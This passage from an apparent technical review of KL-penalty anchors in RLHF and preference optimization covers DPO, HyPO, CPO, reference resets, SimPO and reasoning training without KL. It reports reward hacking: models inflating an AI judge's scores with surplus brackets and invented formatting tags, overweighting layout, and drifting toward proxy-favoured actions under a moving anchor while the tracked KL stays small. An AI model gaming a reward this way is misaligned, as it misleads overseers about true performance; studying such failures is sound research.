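Loosening the penalty where the copy is uncertain is the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic anchor does. Applying λ = √(V/C) separately in each state helps reconcile the two approaches. The penalty should be weaker where the cloning error is large and stronger where the covariance between the reward and its error is large. Zhao, Jin and colleagues' robots receive a reward when they actually complete the task, so there is good reason to trust the reward over the copy. A reward model trained on the copy's responses is likely to be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the copy, so in that case uncertainty about the copy is a poor reason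 to loosen the penalty.

### Changing the strength during training

The right strength can also change as a policy improves. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Boney and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that first learned from recorded data and then practised. The robots were trained with TD3+BC, which penalizes the squared distance from recorded actions. Keeping the penalty at its offline weight of 0.4 prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Removing it worked well for a hopping robot whose data came from random actions, but performance collapsed immediately when the data came from a moderately good policy. No single weight suited every dataset, though higher weights were usually better for narrow datasets and for policies that were already good.

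They therefore adjusted the weight α during practice by

change in α = K_P·(R_avg − R_target) + K_D·max(0, R_avg − R_current),

and kept it between 0 and 0.4. R_current is the score of the latest episode, R_avg is a moving average, and R_target is set at about expert level. K_P and K_D are constants. The weight falls while the average score is below the target, and rises when the latest score drops below the average. If the average is 0.5, the target is 1.05 and the latest episode scores 0.3, the change is −0.55·K_P + 0.2·K_D.

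This controller works because the score is the true outcome. With a flawed proxy, true performance could fall while the proxy score rose, and the second term would not respond to the drop. A developer using a learned reward would need to give the controller regular human ratings or another measure of true performance.

Annealing, which reduces λ on a fixed schedule, has a similar purpose. It is useful when early value estimates are poor and become more accurate with practice, because V then falls and a smaller λ becomes appropriate. But if the reward and anchor stay fixed and training converges, the closed-form policy depends only on the final λ, so a strong initial penalty gives no lasting protection against an action that the final, weaker penalty allows.

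*GuirlVG* (2025) instead scales the penalty with the reward. It trains models to find items on a screen from written instructions, and multiplies λ by each response's reward as a fraction of the maximum. It reports better results with this method than with any fixed strength it tested. Because the penalty is strongest for the highest-scoring responses, it might restrain those that exploit a flawed proxy, but it restrains good responses with the same score equally.

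### Using a KL budget

Developers can also choose the divergence directly and let training adjust λ to reach it, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their targets of 6 and 10 nats. A budget does not require an estimate of Δ. Raising an action's probability from ε to δ, while keeping the others in proportion, takes

δ·ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ)·ln((1 − δ)/(1 − ε))

nats, however large its reward. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.014 nats. A budget of 0.014 nats in that state would keep the action at or below 1% even if the proxy's error were unlimited.

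Limiting unwanted actions still conflicts with allowing rare good ones, but less severely under a KL budget than under a fixed penalty. Raising a good action from 0.01% to 10% takes about 0.6 nats. With the same budget, an unwanted action that starts at 0.1% can reach at most 15%. The fixed penalty that let the good action reach 10% let the unwanted one reach nearly 100%.

These figures apply to a separate budget for each state. A single budget for a whole response lets the policy use most of it on a few decisions, as happened with the teacher that learned to send empty messages. *ARES* (2025) combines separate penalty weights for each token with a controller that tracks the total. It also keeps the penalty out of the reward, because adding it there makes GRPO's comparisons between responses noisier.

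### Estimating excess probability

Any rule for limiting unwanted actions requires an estimate of ε, and ordinary held-out loss does not provide one. The simplest test is to sample responses from the copy and have people check them for behaviour that the trusted policy would avoid. If they find none in n independent samples, ε is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a proxy advantage of 10 and a 1% limit, 3,000 acceptable samples would support λ = 4.3, and 30,000 would support λ = 2.2. This bound applies to the average over prompts, so the test can miss a fault that is common on only a few prompts.

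A deliberately overoptimized policy can make the search more efficient. Developers can tune a test policy with a weak penalty, keep it away from real users, and look for unwanted behaviour that the proxy rewards. They can then estimate the copy's probability of that behaviour from the test policy's samples:

ε = the average of copy(a)/test(a) over all samples, counting acceptable samples as zero.

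In the example where tuning raises an action from 0.1% to 96%, nearly every sample from the test policy contains the action, and each sample that does has a ratio of about 0.00104. A hundred samples from the test policy would give a good estimate of ε, while a hundred from the copy would probably not contain the action.

The proxy's scores for the same samples give an estimate of Δ. People still have to judge whether the trusted policy would behave that way, unless it is a teacher model whose probabilities are available. The estimate is much less precise for long responses, where the ratio can vary by many orders of magnitude. It also covers only behaviour that the test policy has found.

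## Correcting, updating or dropping the anchor

When no single λ both restores good actions and keeps unwanted ones rare, developers can correct the anchor where it seems wrong, replace it during training with newer versions of the tuned policy, or train without an anchor. All three reduce the influence of the copy's errors, but they also weaken the anchor's protection against errors in the reward.

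The Gaussian-process anchor and the pessimistic imitator both replace the original anchor, but neither is yet practical for language models. Recent corrections for these models therefore keep the anchor unchanged and change how the training loss uses it.

### How DPO uses the anchor

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from preference pairs. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If one response's reward is higher by 2, people choose it 88% of the time.

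The closed-form solution gives each reward as λ·log(tuned/anchor) plus a constant that is the same for both responses. The constant cancels in the difference, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the rewards. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(λ·(policy margin − reference margin)).

The policy margin is the tuned policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability of the rejected response. The reference margin is the same difference under the anchor, which DPO papers call the reference.

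Each update pushes the policy margin up with a weight of

σ(−λ·(policy margin − reference margin)).

If training starts from the anchor, the weight is initially 0.5 for every pair. It falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, even when both are negative. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In its example, λ is 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the anchor makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. Once the policy margin reaches −1, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. Learning from this pair has slowed to about a quarter of its initial rate, while the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

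This slowdown is the ordinary effect of a KL penalty, and it does harm only if the anchor assigns too much probability to the rejected response relative to the preferred one. Suppose people choose the preferred response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. Then 88% of the labels push the margin up with a weight of 0.119, and the other 12% push it down with a weight of 0.881. The two effects cancel, so training should stop at a margin of −1, which is also the margin in the closed-form solution, −3 + 2/λ.

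### When DPO and reward-based training diverge

In the closed-form solution, the tuned policy gives the preferred response the higher probability only if

reference margin > −(reward gap)/λ.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and reward-based training have the same objective only if every pair in the data meets this condition. When a pair fails it, reward-based training settles at a negative margin, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin rises. They add that a falling loss can hide the problem, because a policy can improve on the anchor and still favour the rejected response.

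The condition identifies the pairs on which the KL penalty outweighs people's preference, but it does not really mark where the two methods differ. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and each pair has enough of them, DPO reaches the closed-form margin, whether positive or negative. If each pair has a single fixed label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit. This also happens on pairs that meet the condition, and the step in the proof that shows it for failing pairs never uses the fact that they fail. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that reward-based training would also favour the rejected response on pairs where the penalty outweighs the preference.

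They found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the anchor and λ = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. (Reward gap)/λ averaged only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of about 47. An average reward gap of 0.02 would mean that people chose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scores were probably not on the scale required by the formula. With a gap of 2, (reward gap)/λ would be 20 nats, and about 30% of pairs would fail if the margins are roughly normally distributed.

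A negative reference margin may also mean only that the preferred response is longer, because each extra token lowers the probability of a complete response. These counts therefore overstate the frequency of copying errors in the anchor.

### Ignoring the anchor on some pairs

Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, is the correction that Yuan and colleagues propose. It changes one line of the loss, replacing the reference margin with

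max(0, reference margin).

HyPO treats the anchor as neutral when it favours the rejected response and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.731 and the margin at which training should stop from −1 to +2.

A better anchor seems to be only a partial remedy. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B as references on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned one and one that had already been through preference training. The stronger references had negative margins less often, but even the strongest had them on about 45% of pairs.

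The next table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers against GPT-4's own. The scores are the percentage of comparisons each model wins, adjusted for answer length. TR-DPO updates the anchor during training, and SimPO uses no anchor.

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on public demonstrations | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
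| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on public demonstrations | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Across these and two other measures, HyPO's scores averaged 41% higher than DPO's in relative terms. But this version of HyPO also used a SimPO-trained model as its reference and required an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Without these additions, its lead over DPO on the Llama models shrank from 8.9 percentage points to 4.7. HyPO with an ordinary reference also scored about the same as SimPO, which suggests that much of its advantage over SimPO came from building on a SimPO model. The cleanest test changed only the one line. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO, and the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability on 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9%.

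Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping as a baseline and got a length-adjusted score of only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). They do not report a score for ordinary DPO from the same judge and with the same anchor, so this does not contradict HyPO's gain over DPO. CPO keeps the reference margin but demands an additional margin of

γ·(1/anchor(preferred) + 1/anchor(rejected)),

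where γ is a constant. The policy therefore has to move furthest on responses that the anchor considers unlikely, the opposite of what a cautious imitator would do.

They also damaged the anchor on purpose, which few studies have done. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data. They then used each damaged model as both the anchor and the starting policy for preference training on the remaining, correctly labelled pairs.

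| Data used to damage the anchor | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO score | CPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

CPO did much better than DPO at every level of damage. Under DPO, the margins of many pairs improved during training but stayed negative, while CPO moved most of them above zero. Comparisons across damage levels are harder to interpret, because greater damage also meant a worse starting policy and fewer pairs to learn from.

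### What these corrections give up

HyPO and CPO follow the label wherever it conflicts with the anchor. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify wrong labels that the anchor would have counteracted. Suppose a bad response fools labellers into choosing it 88% of the time, although the anchor makes it 1,000 times less likely than the alternative. At λ = 1, DPO would leave it about 135 times less likely than the alternative, while HyPO would make it 7.4 times as likely.

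A developer cannot tell from a negative margin whether the copy has missed a good response or the labellers have rewarded a bad one. Checking a sample of the disagreements by hand would help. If most of the labels are correct, ignoring the anchor on such pairs is reasonable. If the disagreements come from careless or easily fooled labellers, the anchor's resistance to their labels is worth keeping.

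None of these losses controls responses that appear in no pair. The loss depends only on the difference between two log probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely and other responses gain the lost probability. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during the training that leads to it. They also describe Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which learns preferences from fixed pairs but measures the KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. That penalty can detect drift away from the recorded pairs, but it is only as reliable as the probabilities the anchor assigns to the new responses.

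Another correction, MRPO, averages over several reference models. Averaging can restore a good response that one copy missed, but it can also let in a bad response that only one copy allows.

### Resetting the anchor during training

A reference reset replaces the anchor with the current policy, after which training continues under the same penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did this every 200 updates in most of their experiments. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives

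π₁ ∝ anchor·exp(r/λ).

The second round uses π₁ as its anchor, so

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/λ) ∝ anchor·exp(2r/λ).

After k rounds of resetting, the policy is proportional to anchor·exp(k·r/λ), which is the solution for the original anchor with a penalty of λ/k. In theory, resetting is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty. The copy's errors remain in the formula undiminished, but the accumulated reward increasingly outweighs them.

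The results were different in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one, trained on the larger model's judgements, as the proxy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the true reward model scored each policy's summary above the dataset's own. GRPO trained against the proxy, while DPO and TR-DPO learned directly from preference pairs.

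| Model | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

With the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets. They also kept the original anchor and reduced the penalty to λ/k in round k, which in theory should give the same policy as the resets in every round. This did better than a constant penalty but still worse than the resets. They also compared a fixed λ of 0.06 with resets at λ = 0.3, which should be about equivalent after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets.

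The derivation assumes that every round converges to the exact optimum, but real training follows a path toward it and stops early. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there. Their measurements fit this account. After each reset, the gradients grew sharply and then shrank, and as they shrank, the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses also fell. The theory behind this account assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so it does not apply directly to text.

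Resets did not show the same advantage on a second task, general instruction following. The win rate was 16.9% with a fixed anchor and 17.4% with resets for the smallest model, 27.6% and 27.1% for the middle one, and 52.8% and 49.2% for the largest. When the researchers repeated the whole process three times with the middle model, resets did better once. Resets also take more training, because they work best when each round continues well after the proxy reward has levelled off.

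Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) applies the same idea to preference pairs. Moving the reference also ends the slowdown described earlier. In that example, resetting the reference when the policy margin is −1 brings the weight back from 0.119 to 0.5. But resetting restores the weight on every pair, including mislabelled ones. TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues but made little difference in the summarization experiment. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets mainly prevent the exploitation of a separate reward model, which DPO does not have.

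### How a moving anchor loses its tie to the trusted policy

After each reset, the penalty is measured from the policy's latest behaviour. The unwanted action in the earlier example has a probability of 0.1% under the copy and a proxy reward 10 higher than the alternatives. A penalty of λ = 4.3 kept its probability to 1%. The next table shows how that probability changes if the anchor moves after every round.

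| Round | Probability of the unwanted action | KL from the current anchor | KL from the original copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.13 nats | 0.34 nats |
| 3 | 52% | 0.57 nats | 2.9 nats |
| 4 | 92% | 0.38 nats | 6.0 nats |

Anyone who monitors only the penalty would see a policy that never moves more than 0.6 nats from its current anchor. A developer who plans k resets can calculate the final strength, λ/k, and judge whether it is safe. With open-ended resets there is no final strength, and the policy moves towards the highest-scoring responses under the proxy that the copy allows.

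The summarization experiment does not show how serious this is, because it measured average summary quality. An occasional response that no human summarizer would write could have little effect on that average.

Offline reinforcement learning provides direct evidence of a moving anchor going wrong. Hu and colleagues, who had compared anchors cloned from the best and worst episodes, developed a method that improves its own anchor. It starts from the behaviour policy and repeats two steps. It estimates the value of the current policy's actions, then finds a better policy under a KL penalty towards the current one. For finitely many states and actions, they prove that after t rounds the policy's value is within

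(1/(1 − γ)²)·√(2·log|A|/t)

of the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes. Here γ is the discount factor and |A| the number of actions. With γ = 0.9 and four actions, guaranteeing a gap of 1 takes about 28,000 rounds, but in small grid worlds the method found the best route at every penalty strength they tried. Ordinary regularization towards the behaviour policy failed on poor data when the penalty was strong.

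The proof depends on exact updates, which can never give probability to an action that the original policy excludes. Neural networks make approximate updates, and small errors can move the policy outside the data. The next round then uses the resulting policy as its anchor. When Hu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with only the moving anchor, it performed poorly, whether they made one update per round or several.

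Their remedy was to keep a second penalty that pulled the policy towards the recorded actions. Putting 50% or 70% of the total weight on the moving anchor usually worked best. With only 10% on the moving anchor, the policy learned quickly but its final performance was lower, and with 90% it sometimes drifted and ended up performing badly. Over 23 standard tasks, the combined method's scores totalled 1,761, compared with 1,185 for TD3+BC, the method it extends.

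The closed-form solution shows how the second penalty limits drift. Suppose a fraction w of the penalty applies to the moving anchor and the rest to the original copy. Each round then gives

new policy ∝ currentʷ · original¹⁻ʷ · exp(r/λ),

and repeated rounds converge to the solution for the original copy with a strength of (1 − w)·λ. With w = 0.5, the unwanted action in the table would level off at 9.5% however many rounds followed. This keeps the tie to the original copy, but the copy's errors then count in full at that strength.

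### Objectives without a reference

Some preference methods drop the reference model altogether. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token and uses the loss

−log σ(λ·(average for preferred − average for rejected) − γ),

where γ is a target margin. Averaging removes the advantage that short responses have when the score is a total, and the loss no longer depends on any copy's probabilities. ORPO adds a contrast between the two responses to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones. The contrast compares their odds, p/(1 − p), instead of their probabilities.

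SimPO beat DPO on all four models in the table of AlpacaEval scores. Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO won 25.9% of length-adjusted comparisons and DPO won 25.1%, but DPO won more without the adjustment. ORPO reached 17.3% in the same test. Yuan and colleagues compared SimPO and DPO on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and SimPO did better on one measure and worse on the other two.

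Such a policy stays in place largely because of where it starts and how little it trains. Yuan and colleagues made a single pass through the pairs, about 480 updates, with a very small learning rate. The policy cannot move far in so few small updates, but nothing in SimPO's loss would stop it from moving further if training continued. ORPO constrains the policy more, because its supervised term rewards giving high probability to the preferred responses. This term is a cloning loss, so it guards against missing probability but does little about excess probability.

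In theory, a model trained without an anchor loses variety in its responses, as Korbak and colleagues describe. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that this loss also erases the preferences of minorities among the labelers. The result concerns maximizing a separate reward, which SimPO and ORPO do not do, but they also lack a term that preserves the range of the original model's responses. AlpacaEval would not reveal such a loss, because it judges one answer at a time.

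### Removing the KL term in reasoning training

The teams that built GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, left out the KL penalty when training them on tasks with checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues mention both models, along with Kimi K2, whose developers kept the penalty for stability. The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that a program that checks the final answer is hard to exploit, while a penalty keeps the model too close to its initial way of reasoning.

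The same researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two small Qwen 2.5 models. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
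|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the AI judge, removing it left the larger model solving fewer problems than before training. Models trained this way learned to raise their scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Its strength came from earlier experiments and had not been tuned for this task, so a different setting might have done better with either the program or the judge.

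Even a reward computed by a program can favor the wrong behavior. On GSM8K, a response could earn up to 3 points for layout but only 2 for a correct answer, and the model trained without a KL penalty overemphasized layout. On a harder set of problems with its own rule-based reward, training without the penalty first raised accuracy on the most difficult categories from 11.7% to 15.2%, but accuracy then fell to 14.3% while results on the easiest categories kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues did not report a KL run on that set, so it is unclear whether an anchor would have prevented the decline.

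The copy still influences training after the penalty is dropped, because in this kind of training a model learns only from responses that it samples, and at first it samples them from the copy. If a response has a probability of one in a million, a run of 250,000 samples has about a 22% chance of producing it at least once, assuming its probability does not change. A response with a probability of 0.1% would appear about 250 times, often enough for a flawed reward to make it common. The starting policy therefore gives some protection against the rarest excess behaviour and very little against the rest. For the same reason, the model is unlikely to learn the rarest good responses.

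The gradient penalty in the table is one possible replacement. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from policies whose proxy reward changes sharply with small changes in their parameters. The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy. The penalty adds little to training time. In one experiment, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per update, and the penalty lengthened the rest of the update from 0.06 seconds to 0.15.

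It also needs no anchor, so it avoids a copy's errors but does nothing to preserve the trusted policy. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong. For example, if a reward model always scores flattery too highly, there might be no sharp peak for training to avoid.
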